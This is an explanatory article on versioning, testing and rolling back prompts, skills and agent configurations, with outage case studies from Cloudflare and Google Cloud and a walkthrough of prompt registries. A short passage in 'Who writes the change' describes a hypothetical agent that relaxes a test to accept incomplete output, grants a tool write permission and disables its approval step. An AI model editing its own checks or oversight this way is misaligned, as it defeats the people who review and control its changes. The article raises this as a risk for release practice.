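# Versioning and releasing prompts, skills and agent configurations in production

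## What is deployed when an LLM agent is deployed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An agent is an LLM running in a loop, where it can call tools, such as an order lookup or a payment function, and act on the results. An agent's behavior depends partly on the model, but also on written instructions, the tools it can use, and files and settings that a team can change in minutes without touching program code. The agent configuration consists of everything outside the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the program code. Changing it in a live service is a problem of release engineering, the part of software work that covers delivering new versions to users and withdrawing them if they turn out badly.

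### A refund agent and its parts

Take an online shop whose support agent can look up orders, answer questions and issue refunds. The example borrows from a test environment that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built around a fictional retailer with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent there has fifteen tools, seven of which change the retailer's database. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, is the text of the retailer's policy. An agent in commercial use would typically have these parts:

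| Part | In the refund agent | A typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | One dated version of a provider's model | Moving to the provider's newer model |
| System prompt | The shop's policy on returns and refunds | Rewording one rule |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and arguments of each function, such as `return_delivered_order_items` | Rewriting a description |
| Skills | Stored instructions for damaged goods, which the agent loads when a customer reports damage | Adding a step that asks for a photo |
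| Decoding parameters | Settings for how the model generates text, such as temperature (the degree of randomness) and maximum length | Lowering the temperature |
| Retrieval index | A searchable store of help pages, from which the agent receives relevant passages | Rebuilding the index after the help pages change |
| Harness code | The program that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and shortens long conversations | Fixing a bug in the shortening |

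Writers disagree about what the harness includes. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and so counts prompts, skills and model settings as harness. *SkVM* (2026) describes the harness as closer to a plain program that sits between the model and its environment, registers tools, dispatches calls and controls how much history fits into the input. The narrower meaning is more useful for release work because program code and prompt text often reach production by different routes and under different checks.

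The parts of an agent around the model matter a good deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects comparisons from coding benchmarks. In the best controlled comparison, a package of harness changes raised the number of tasks the same model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though this is a difference of only five solved tasks out of 50.

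### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and the refund agent can work the same way. In a case from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a credit card.

1. The harness assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the tool definitions, any passages from the retrieval index and the customer's message. It sends this, with the decoding parameters, to the model snapshot.
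2. The model returns either a message for the customer or a request for a tool call. In this case it requests the order record.
3. The harness runs the lookup, appends the record to the input and queries the model again. The record shows that the customer paid with a gift card.
4. Under the policy in the system prompt, a refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. The correct output is a message that declines the credit card and offers the gift card.
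5. The customer agrees. The harness adds the reply to the growing input, the model requests `return_delivered_order_items` with the gift card as payment method, and the harness runs it. A closing message ends the turn.

In the conversation that *LedgerAgent* reproduces, the model got the fourth step wrong and offered the credit card. A separate check in the program stopped the tool call and sent the reason back to the model, which then completed the return correctly. The policy text guides the model, but the model can still violate it, so anything that must never happen needs a check in code.

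The exchange above took four calls to the model, and each call included the system prompt. Suppose a support manager replaces the refund rule with "refund customers to the payment method they prefer". This changes no program code. If the harness fetches its prompt from a prompt registry (a store of numbered prompt versions), the new line can be live everywhere within about a minute. It is then part of every conversation, including those about late parcels and wrong addresses, and a customer who paid by gift card can probably get the money on a credit card. Whether anything stops the payment depends on the tool. Yao and colleagues wrote some of their retailer's rules into the tools as checks and relied on the model to follow others.

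How much a line of the prompt matters depends on what the model would do without it. Yao and colleagues removed the whole policy from the prompt and reran their tests. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop tests, but it fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the tests for a fictional airline, which had more intricate rules about baggage and fares. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that the shop's rules are closer to common sense than the airline's. That still seems right, although GPT-4o is a 2024 model and newer ones follow instructions better.

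A line in a prompt can also harm behavior it doesn't appear to concern. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, when the company added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained of worse results, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one to measure their effects and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it. It blamed the instruction in combination with other prompt changes, a kind of problem that testing edits one at a time can miss.

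### Release practice, from code to language models

Software teams already track changes to code with version control, usually with a program called Git. Git stores every saved state of a project's files, along with who changed what and when. A team can compare two states line by line (a diff) or restore an old one.

In continuous integration, programmers frequently merge their work into a shared copy, and a server builds the program and runs its tests each time. A failed test normally blocks the merge. In continuous deployment, changes that pass also go to the live system automatically, often to a small share of users before the rest.

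Rollback returns the live system to an earlier version. It works well when the old version is still available and the new one has had no lasting effects. Restoring yesterday's prompt for the refund agent, for example, does not bring back money that the agent paid out this morning. Updates are also difficult for long-running agents, which may be halfway through a task when the change is made. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic handled this in its research agent by running the old and new versions together and gradually moving traffic to the new one.

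DevOps combines software development with operations, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) traces how the practice spread to machine learning. A trained model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as on code, so MLOps (machine-learning operations) added versioning of data and models, automated retraining, registries for finished models, and monitoring of predictions after release.

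MLOps teams often train their own models from scratch on large amounts of labelled data. LLMOps extends MLOps to applications built on language models. According to *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026), it starts from a pretrained model and adds concerns such as prompts, retrieval, guardrails and the cost of each request. Teams then often revise a prompt or a collection of documents from week to week, and may never retrain the model.

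Another company often supplies the agent's model and can update it on its own schedule. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, cites a measurement in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 84% right on a task and the June version got only 51% on the same task. An application could therefore get worse without its team changing a word of the prompt. For this reason, Dingler counts the identity of the target model as part of the prompt, along with the templates, examples, retrieval logic and decoding parameters, and treats a change to any of them as a new version. He also warns that LLMOps dashboards can show that behaviour changed, but a team cannot tell from them whether the change is an error unless it has written down what it wanted.

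### How prompt text differs from code

Developers can easily apply version control for code to prompts stored as text files, but code testing practices are harder to apply.

The same input can produce different outputs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks with simulated tools and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs in all. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The order of tool calls varied much less, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, while the arguments in those calls scored 0.69. Only variation in tool order was associated with failure. When the order was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was not. For the refund agent, this suggests testing which tools ran and how they changed the customer's order, rather than the exact wording of the apology.

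Yagubyan's models are old, but newer ones vary too. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the main themes in the same 1,000 customer-support records. Pairs of answers differed by an average of 0.77, on a scale from 0 (the same themes) to 1 (no theme in common). For two lists of five themes, that means about one theme in common. When the agent instead worked from a stored set of categories, the average fell to 0.10, so the builder can control much of the variation. Setting the temperature to zero does not always eliminate it. Bagal and colleagues cite earlier work in which hosted models varied even under settings that should have made them deterministic.

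An average success rate hides this. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure they call pass^k, the chance that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single run but under 25% in all of eight. Had every task carried the same 61% chance, the figure for eight runs would have been about 2%, so the failures must have clustered in some tasks while others passed nearly every time. A single run of a test suite can miss a good deal of that.

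A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects code with a missing bracket or, in many languages, a call with the wrong kind of argument. Prompts have no equivalent check, so a system prompt loads without an error even if it contains two contradictory refund rules or is missing half its text. A program can check some parts of the configuration, such as whether tool definitions follow the required format and whether all the blanks in a template are filled in. But a team can find out whether the words produce the intended behaviour only by running them. Langfuse's *Prompt CI/CD*, a guide from a company that sells prompt-management software, therefore uses scored runs on a set of test cases in place of the compiler and the exact test, with an evaluation gate that blocks any version whose scores are too low.

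Those runs cost money because every model call in a prompt test is billed, whereas rerunning a suite of code tests costs next to nothing. Dingler counts the calls by multiplying the number of test cases by the samples per case and the model calls in each. Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per conversation for the agent and $0.23 for the model that played the customer. At those prices, eight runs of all 115 shop tasks cost about $560. They put a single run of the suite at around $200, which is more than their unit prices add up to, so these figures only give the rough size of the bill. Input made up 95.9% of the agent's cost, mostly from the long policy and the tool definitions, which the harness resends with every call.

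Dingler thinks this bill is why so many teams test prompts poorly. They see the expense with every change, but they don't see the incidents that testing prevents. This is plausible, but he offers it as a hypothesis and has not measured it.

### Who writes the change

The discussion so far has assumed that a person edits the prompt, though not necessarily a programmer. Langfuse notes that product managers and domain experts often own prompts, and that their edits tend to bypass the engineers' release process. Still, a colleague can ask the support manager who rewrote the refund rule for her reason.

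A prompt optimizer is a program that generates many wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best on a metric. Dingler ran one, GEPA, on eight support tickets with severity labels that followed a human-written rubric. The starting instruction classified six tickets correctly and the winning instruction classified seven, which is no evidence of improvement in a sample of eight. The winning instruction also contained stray deliberation from the model that wrote it and broke off in the middle of a guideline. The optimizer accepted it anyway because it used only the score and did not check the form of the text.

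An agent can also edit its own configuration or another agent's. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents already write parts of their own harness code and configuration. They describe how this could go wrong in small steps. An agent relaxes a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write permission, then switches off the approval that governed the tool. Each edit might look minor on its own. The refund agent could begin similarly by saving a note to its own skills that refunds to a credit card end conversations sooner.

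*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents build complete customer-service agents from a business's scattered records and, in some tasks, by questioning a simulated client. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, against 82.2% for a reference written by experts. Building an agent from raw records is much harder than editing one line, so the gap is weak evidence about small edits. But one of the causes that Shi and colleagues identify probably applies to small edits too. The coding agents checked their work with their own tests, which missed the same problems they had missed.

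Release practices developed around changes written by people. A reviewer reads a short diff, asks what it is for, and approves it only if the answer makes sense. The only reason available for an optimizer's change is a score, and an agent may have written both a change and the test it passes. Teams need to know how to version, test, release and reverse changes to an agent's configuration, and which of those steps still work when no person wrote the change.

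## How often configuration changes cause outages

Operators of large internet services were changing the configuration of live programs long before anyone deployed a prompt, and they have kept records of what went wrong. For these services, configuration means the values and data files that a running program reads, such as the share of users who see a new feature. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), The Morning Paper's summary of a paper on Facebook's system, describes thousands of people making thousands of these changes. Automated tools also make some, for example to shift traffic between regions.

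Many engineers believe that configuration changes are a leading cause of outages. The host of a Meta podcast (2026) said that when engineers write the postmortem of a major outage, there is a good chance they will name a configuration change as the root cause. The five published counts below mostly support this belief in a weak sense, since configuration ranks among the top few causes but clearly ranks first in only one count.

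### Five counts of incidents

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of the company's internal postmortems. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) uses public status reports from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal incident database.

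Two more figures come from Facebook. The first is 16%, which *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) repeats from an earlier paper. It is based on three months of high-impact incidents, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*. The second is a count that covers only the networks inside data centers, reproduced in MaisonBisson's *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook*.

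| Source | Period | Incidents counted | Configuration's share | Other large categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2010–2017 | Thousands of postmortems, by trigger | 31% | Binary pushes (releases of a new compiled program) 37%, changes in user behavior 9% |
| Talluri and colleagues | 2020 | About 136 public reports with a usable cause | Most common cause | Overload, network problems |
| Chen and colleagues | June 2020–February 2024 | High-severity incidents in generative-AI services; Microsoft keeps the number secret | 24.5% | Infrastructure 27.2%, code bugs 21.5% |
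| Zhang and colleagues, on Facebook | Three months, 2015 or earlier | High-impact incidents | 16% | Zhang and colleagues give none |
| MaisonBisson, on Facebook | 2011–2018 | Data-center network incidents | 13% | Maintenance 17%, hardware 13% |

### Why the shares differ

Google counts the triggers of outages separately from the root causes that allowed them to happen. Configuration pushes account for 31% of triggers, but configuration is not among the five largest categories of root cause. The top two are software, at 41.35%, and failures of the development process, at 20.23%. When a new setting triggers an outage by exposing an existing bug, Google can record a configuration push as the trigger and software as the root cause. Chen and colleagues assigned each incident only the root cause that seemed most prominent, so they had to classify such a case as either configuration or code.

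The categories also vary. Chen and colleagues counted expired credentials as operation errors, but another team might have counted them as configuration problems. Their 24.5% consists of wrong values (13.1%), updates that clashed with other components or versions (6.4%), and settings that were missing, disabled or too tight (5.0%). The last group includes fixed limits, such as a timeout, that worked until traffic surged. Such limits can fail without anyone changing the configuration, so 24.5% is not the share of incidents that configuration changes caused.

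Public reports are also limited because the operator decides how much to explain. In the 2020 sample, 45.69% of the events had no stated root cause. Talluri and colleagues left out Amazon's cloud because it gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. If operators explain some kinds of failure more readily than others, the ranking of causes will be wrong, and outsiders can't tell by how much. In the 2020 sample, configuration was by a wide margin the leading cause of outages that hit several regions, whereas single-region outages had several leading causes. That pattern is harder to dismiss, and it fits how the systems work, since a failed machine is in one place and a bad setting can spread to every region.

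There is also decent evidence that changes of some kind cause many incidents. *Fail at Scale*, a 2015 article by Maurer, a Facebook engineer, reports that incidents fell substantially at weekends although traffic stayed about the same. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees had to write peer reviews. These findings don't separate configuration changes from code releases, because engineers on holiday make neither.

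None of these counts gives the number of changes made, and without that number a share of outages says nothing about how risky a single change is. Take Google's two largest triggers. If $N$ is the number of pushes of each kind and $r$ is the number of outages per push, then

$$\frac{r_{\text{config}}}{r_{\text{binary}}}=\frac{31}{37}\times\frac{N_{\text{binary}}}{N_{\text{config}}}.$$

If Google made equal numbers of configuration and binary pushes, a configuration push would be 84% as likely to cause an outage as a binary push. If it made ten configuration pushes for every binary push, a configuration push would be about a twelfth as likely to cause one. Google does not publish the actual ratio. Zhang and colleagues report that Facebook engineers committed configuration changes thousands of times a day, much more often than source code changes. The average configuration change may well be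 safer than the average code change. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) raises this possibility and a simpler one, that people remember the write-ups that mention configuration and forget the rest.

The share helps an operator decide where to focus its efforts to prevent outages, and the rate per change would help it decide how carefully to check each edit. But neither measures how far the damage spreads, and two outages in 2025 suggest that damage from configuration changes spreads unusually far.

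### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a program. The model needs a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses for scoring, which normally has about 60 entries. Cloudflare rebuilds the file from a database query every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so the model can keep up with new bots. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the sequence of events, with times in UTC.

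1. At 11:05, engineers changed permissions in the database. Users could now see descriptions of some underlying tables as well as the main ones.
2. The query that builds the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name, without specifying which database it meant. With the new permissions it also returned columns from the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates.
3. The oversized file went out to Cloudflare's machines. To save time, the bot module reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. The new file exceeded that limit, and the latest version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, had no code to deal with the resulting error. It crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.
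4. Only part of the database cluster had the new permissions at this point. Every five minutes the query could therefore produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack that was flooding the network with traffic. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down as well, although it runs on someone else's infrastructure, and this made an attack look more likely.
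5. At about 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by letting two services bypass the failing proxy. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the production of new files and tested an earlier version, and by 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network. The last services recovered at 17:06.

It took more than two hours to find the file and less than an hour to replace it. Most of the traffic came back soon after the old version was in place.

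One program wrote Cloudflare's feature file, and others distributed and loaded it, without anyone editing or reading it. The loading code had a size limit but no sensible way to handle a file that exceeded it, presumably because the file came from inside the company. The first remedy Prince lists is to treat Cloudflare's own configuration files like user input, which engineers normally assume will sometimes be malformed or hostile.

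A reviewer of the original change would probably not have caught the problem, because the change concerned database permissions and had no visible connection to bots. Cloudflare was rolling it out gradually, but the feature file was distributed separately and quickly to every machine, so the effect was still sudden. The gradual rollout also made the fault intermittent, and so harder to diagnose.

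### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Five months earlier, Google Cloud had failed in a similar way. A program called Service Control checks each incoming request against the customer's permissions and quotas (limits on use). Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a Google customer's status page that reposts the full incident report, traces the fault to new quota-checking code that Google released on 29 May. Google rolled out the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. No such policy existed yet, so the lines that later broke the program never ran during the rollout.

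On 12 June, at about 10:45 in California, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. In each region, the new code tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) includes Google's preliminary summary, which attributes the outage to an "invalid automated quota update", so a program may have written the faulty data here too.

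Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, far more quickly than Cloudflare's would. They had built the new policy check with a "red button" to turn it off, and they finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. Recovery in one large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from.

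Both outages would probably appear in Google's tables with configuration as the trigger and software as the root cause. Google had tested its code in stages, but the code had never run on the data that broke it, and that data then reached every region at once. Releasing the data in stages too would have confined the crash to one region.

### The controls operators added

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month after the company's November outage, set out a plan to prevent another. A second outage had already happened on 5 December, when Cloudflare rushed out a change to a security tool to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular programming framework. For about 25 minutes, its network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it. In both cases, a configuration change had reached data centers in hundreds of cities within seconds. Cloudflare had long released its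 software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal if something looked wrong, but it had not applied this method to configuration.

A program can validate a configuration file before anything loads it. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (Ranković, Šiljić and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares each configuration with a schema, which defines the required fields and the values they may take, and rejects any that don't match. A rule against blank fields might have stopped Google's policy, and a maximum length would have stopped Cloudflare's feature file. Zhang and colleagues studied 1,178 configuration-related code changes in four open-source systems and found that developers had added most checking code only after something failed. More than half of those late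 checks were basic ones of this kind.

Ranković and colleagues divide configuration problems into plain errors such as typos, subtle errors such as a setting that slows a service down, and valid changes that expose a bug in the program. Their validation schemas mainly catch the plain errors.

In **staged propagation**, a configuration change reaches a few machines or users first, and the system monitors them before going further. Maurer describes Facebook testing every new configuration on a small set of servers, even when engineers intended it for only 1% of users, because a setting that crashes a server would harm everyone who depends on it. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes Meta using a whole region as the test group. Staging slows releases, and Cloudflare wanted speed because attackers change their methods quickly, but its engineers concluded that near-instant deployment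 is "rarely necessary". Google also promised to slow the copying of its policy data, even though quotas have to apply worldwide.

When a program can't read a new configuration, it can keep using the old one and alert an engineer. Maurer recommended this in 2015, arguing that stale settings are generally better than errors. Cloudflare adopted the rule a decade later under the name "fail stale". If there is no usable old copy, the team must have decided in advance whether the service should continue without the check that uses the configuration ("fail open") or stop ("fail closed"). Cloudflare chose to let traffic through when the check is bot scoring, but the operator of a payment system might reasonably choose to stop the service.

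Google's kill switch, called a "red button", worked only because engineers had built it before they needed it. Once it was ready, rolling it out still took about 15 minutes. Operators must also be able to reach the switch. During Cloudflare's outages, the company's security systems locked some engineers out of the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since set up backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practiced using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

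Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, published on 1 May 2026, announced that the work was complete. The main addition, a system called Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses it automatically if they are bad. Teams can use it for a data file or a single on-off flag. Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented both outages. That is believable for faults of the same kind, but it is the company's own judgment, and the announcement doesn't compare outage rates before and after the changes.

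There have been more incidents so far in 2026, but individual cases can't show what share of outages configuration changes cause. In January, automation was again involved when a routing policy error at Cloudflare leaked internet routes from a router in Miami. In October, a zone in Google Cloud's UK region went down for about six hours because of an external power failure, which more careful configuration would not have prevented (Google Cloud, 2026).

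### Failures that raise no error

The controls above work best when a bad change breaks something visibly, as happened in both of the large outages in 2025. Programs crashed, error rates jumped, and operators knew within minutes that something was wrong, even when they didn't know the cause.

Part of Cloudflare's network failed differently that day. Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which kept running when it received the oversized file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those customers saw no error pages, but any with rules to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real people.

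A bad prompt usually fails the way the older proxy did. The support manager's new refund rule would pass any schema check, and keeping the last good version of the prompt wouldn't help by itself, because nothing would trigger the agent to fall back on it.

In 14.5% of the AI-service incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, either the service returned invalid output without an error or a content filter malfunctioned. Users often noticed these incidents before any monitor did. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The gap partly reflects how new the generative-AI services were, since nearly half were still in development or preview, and the data end in early 2024. But the paper's example monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, so it would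 miss a refund sent to the wrong card, because that call succeeds.

Teams can therefore use the same staged release and rollback systems for prompts, but they need a different way to detect problems. Users' complaints revealed the problem with the word limit in Claude Code's prompt. Before a system like Snapstone could automatically reverse a bad refund rule, the shop would have to define what counts as a worse answer and find a way to measure it.

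## Prompt registries and the model registries they came from

To reverse a bad refund rule, the shop needs a copy of the old wording and a record of when each wording was live. A prompt registry can provide both. Its design comes almost unchanged from the model registry, which machine-learning teams built to track trained models.

### Model registries: from stages to aliases

Suppose the shop also trains a small model that estimates whether a return request is fraudulent, and retrains it every month. After a year it has a dozen large files of numbers that nobody can tell apart by looking. A model registry groups them under one name and gives each a version number. In MLflow, an open-source machine-learning platform, the first model registered under a name becomes version 1 and each later one gets the next number. MLflow also links each version to the training run that produced it, so an engineer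 can look up the data and parameters behind it.

Someone then has to decide which version the live system loads. Older registries used stages for this. *Managing the model stage*, the documentation for Neptune's now-discontinued registry, lists four: None, Staging, Production and Archived. Databricks, a data-platform company that hosts MLflow for its customers, also had four fixed stages. A new fraud model would start in None, move to Staging for tests, and move to Production once a person had approved the request. The shop's program loaded whichever model was in Production, so it didn't need a version number.

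Databricks' *Migrate workflows and models to Unity Catalog* notes that several versions could be in Production at once under this scheme, and that a program requesting the stage got the latest of them. If version 5 of the fraud model turned out badly, putting version 4 back in Production would have changed nothing until someone also moved version 5 out. The stage names were also fixed, so there was no stage for a European model or for one on trial with a few customers.

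An alias is a movable name that points to exactly one version. Databricks lets a team create up to ten per model and choose the names. If the alias `champion` points to version 4, the team releases version 5 by pointing `champion` at it, and rolls back by pointing it at version 4 again. According to MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, a program that loads the model by alias picks up the new version the next time it runs the loading code, without any change to the program. Aliases have replaced stages for marking which version programs should load, and tags such as `validation_status: approved` have replaced them for recording how far a version has got through its checks.

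Replacing stages with aliases removed the request for human approval that came with a stage transition. Databricks instead offers "deployment jobs", automatic sequences that evaluate a new version, can wait for a person's approval, and then deploy it. A team that doesn't set one up relies on access permissions alone to control what reaches the live system.

### What a prompt registry stores

Databricks' *Prompt Registry* describes the same structure with text in place of trained models: named prompts, numbered versions, aliases and tags. Langfuse calls its aliases labels. The entry for the support manager's new refund rule might look like this:

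| Field | Refund agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `shop.support.refund_agent` | Identifies the prompt across all its versions |
| Version | 13 | Points to one exact wording; the registry assigns the number |
| Template | "You are helping {{customer_name}}. Refund customers to the payment method they prefer…" | Holds the text, with gaps for values that change |
| Commit message | "Let customers choose where refunds go" | Gives the reason for the change |
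| Author and time | Support manager, 3 March, 09:40 | Tells colleagues whom to ask |
| Aliases | `production` points to 12, `staging` to 13 | Determine which version each environment gets |
| Tags | `tested_with`, followed by a model name | Hold whatever else the team wants to note |
| Access rights | Managers may save; administrators may move `production` | Separate writing from releasing |
| Evaluation results | Link to a run on the shop's test conversations | Shows how the version scored |

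The harness fills in the template's variables for each request. Databricks marks these variables with double braces. A template can be a single block of text or a list of messages with roles such as "system" and "user".

Saved versions are immutable, so even correcting a typo creates a new one, and "version 12" in a log always refers to the same words. However, Databricks' *Prompt Registry reference* includes a function for deleting single versions, so a team that deletes too freely can lose wording it later wants to restore.

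A prompt registry records less about where a version came from than a model registry does. A trained model comes from a run with known data and settings, whereas a prompt is usually written by a person. The person's reason for writing it is recorded in the commit message, if anywhere, and Databricks makes that message optional. A linked evaluation run shows how the version scored, but not what its author intended.

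*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) collects questions that developers ask about their prompts, including what changed between two versions and which version a particular run used. A registry can show the changes with a diff, but it only has a record of the versions it handed out. The harness has to log the version with every model call to show which one a run used. Langfuse's client library does this if the programmer passes the prompt object along with the call.

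The log matters because the same model can behave differently under instructions that users never see. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracked the instructions that five coding agents sent to their models across 1,886 releases and concluded that the model's name and the user's prompt do not fully explain differences in output.

Vendors have begun to use the pattern for other parts of an agent. MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* covers the servers that supply agents with tools. Each server version has a number and a status, such as draft, active or deprecated, and teams point aliases at the versions they want agents to use.

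### One edit, from saving to serving

Version 12 of the refund prompt, with the original refund rule, is live. With Langfuse's product, the manager's edit would take the following route.

1. The manager changes the sentence in the registry's web interface and saves it with the label `staging`. The registry creates version 13. Customers still get version 12.
2. The save can trigger a test run on stored conversations, whose scores an approver compares with those of version 12.
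3. The approver moves the label `production` from version 12 to version 13. This is the release, although at this moment no server has the new text yet.
4. Each server that runs the harness has a copy of version 12 in memory. By default the client library treats that copy as fresh for 60 seconds, and then asks the registry again for whatever `production` points to. It receives version 13.
5. The harness fills in the customer's name and logs the version number with the call.

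Suppose refunds start going to the wrong cards an hour later. The approver points `production` back at version 12, and the servers load the old text as their copies expire, without a rebuild or restart.

The delay is short but can be estimated. Assume that servers refresh their copies at evenly spread times and that a copy lasts for a time $T$. At time $t$ after the label moves, a share $1-t/T$ of the servers still has the bad version. If customers start $\lambda$ conversations per minute, the number that begin on the bad prompt after the rollback is

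$$\lambda\int_0^T\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)dt=\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With ten new conversations a minute and a one-minute cache, that is about five. A shorter cache reduces the number, but it sends more requests to the registry and makes the agent more dependent on it.

To move an alias back, a team needs to know which version it pointed to before. Databricks' reference gives sample code that saves the current version under a second alias, `production-previous`, before each release. This works for one bad release, but if version 13 fails and a hurried fix, version 14, fails too, `production-previous` points to 13. The sample code also ignores any error when saving the old pointer, on the assumption that no earlier version exists. A team that copies the code should probably also record the last version it trusted separately.

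### How registries fail

For up to a minute after each release, some servers have the old prompt and some have the new one. If the harness fetches the prompt before every model call, a customer can start a conversation under one refund rule and finish it under another. Fetching once per conversation avoids this, but long conversations then stay on a bad version after a rollback. Langfuse's library also refreshes its cached copies in the background. With this kind of cache, the first request after a copy expires usually still gets the old text while the new text is being fetched. A server that gets few requests could therefore use the bad prompt once more, well after the rollback.

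The registry can also be down. A running server may be able to continue with its cached copy, but one that has just started has none. The usual remedy is to ship a fallback copy with the program. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found this arrangement in OpenAI's Codex. Codex ships with its prompts in a bundled file and refreshes them from a remote address when it can, using a short identifier to check whether the remote version has changed.

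A bundled copy goes out of date, however. If the shop tightened its refund policy in May but last built the program in March, a registry outage in June brings back the March policy. That is still better than no policy. Databricks' loading function has an option that returns an empty value instead of stopping with an error when it can't find a prompt. Code that doesn't check for the empty value may let the agent answer customers without any instructions.

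Another failure occurs when the template and the code change separately. If the manager renames `{{customer_name}}` to `{{name}}` but the harness still supplies `customer_name`, the program either stops with an error or sends the model a prompt that still contains `{{name}}`, depending on the library. The notation can also cause trouble, because some popular frameworks use single braces and Databricks has to convert templates for them.

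Model registries partly guard against this. Databricks requires each model in its newer registry to have a signature, which declares the inputs the model takes and the outputs it returns. The Databricks function for saving a prompt takes a name, a template, a message and tags, but no declaration of what the calling code will supply. A team can add its own check that compares the new template's variables with those of the live version before moving the alias.

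A registry also makes it easy to release a change that no engineer has read. Langfuse had no built-in approval process for prompts as of July 2026. An administrator can protect the `production` label so that ordinary members can't move it, but only on some paid plans, and only the enterprise editions log who moved which label. Dingler recounts that in May 2025 one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of every change. He doesn't say that xAI used a registry, so the case shows the danger of skipping review rather than of any particular way of storing prompts.

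Some organizations may need stricter rules than a protected label. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a prompt repository for public bodies. Each prompt lists its author group and intended purpose, a maintainer must review changes, and designated outside organizations can block a release until someone has logged a decision on their objection. In Mushkani's pilot, which used artificially generated incidents, the average time to fix a harmful output fell from 30.5 hours in an open repository to 5.6 hours in one with the veto. These times follow from assumptions about the workflow, so they aren't estimates of how fast a real agency would respond.

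### Git or a runtime registry

Many teams store prompts in Git with the rest of their code instead. hamel.dev's *How should I version and manage prompts?* (2025) argues for this, and its best argument is that the prompt and code go live together. For example, an engineer might give a refund agent a tool for inspecting photos of damaged goods and add a line to the prompt telling the model when to use it. In Git, both changes can be in one commit. A colleague reviews them together, they reach production in the same release, and reverting the commit removes both. If the prompt is in a registry, someone has to time two releases. If the prompt goes first, the model will try to call a tool that doesn't exist.

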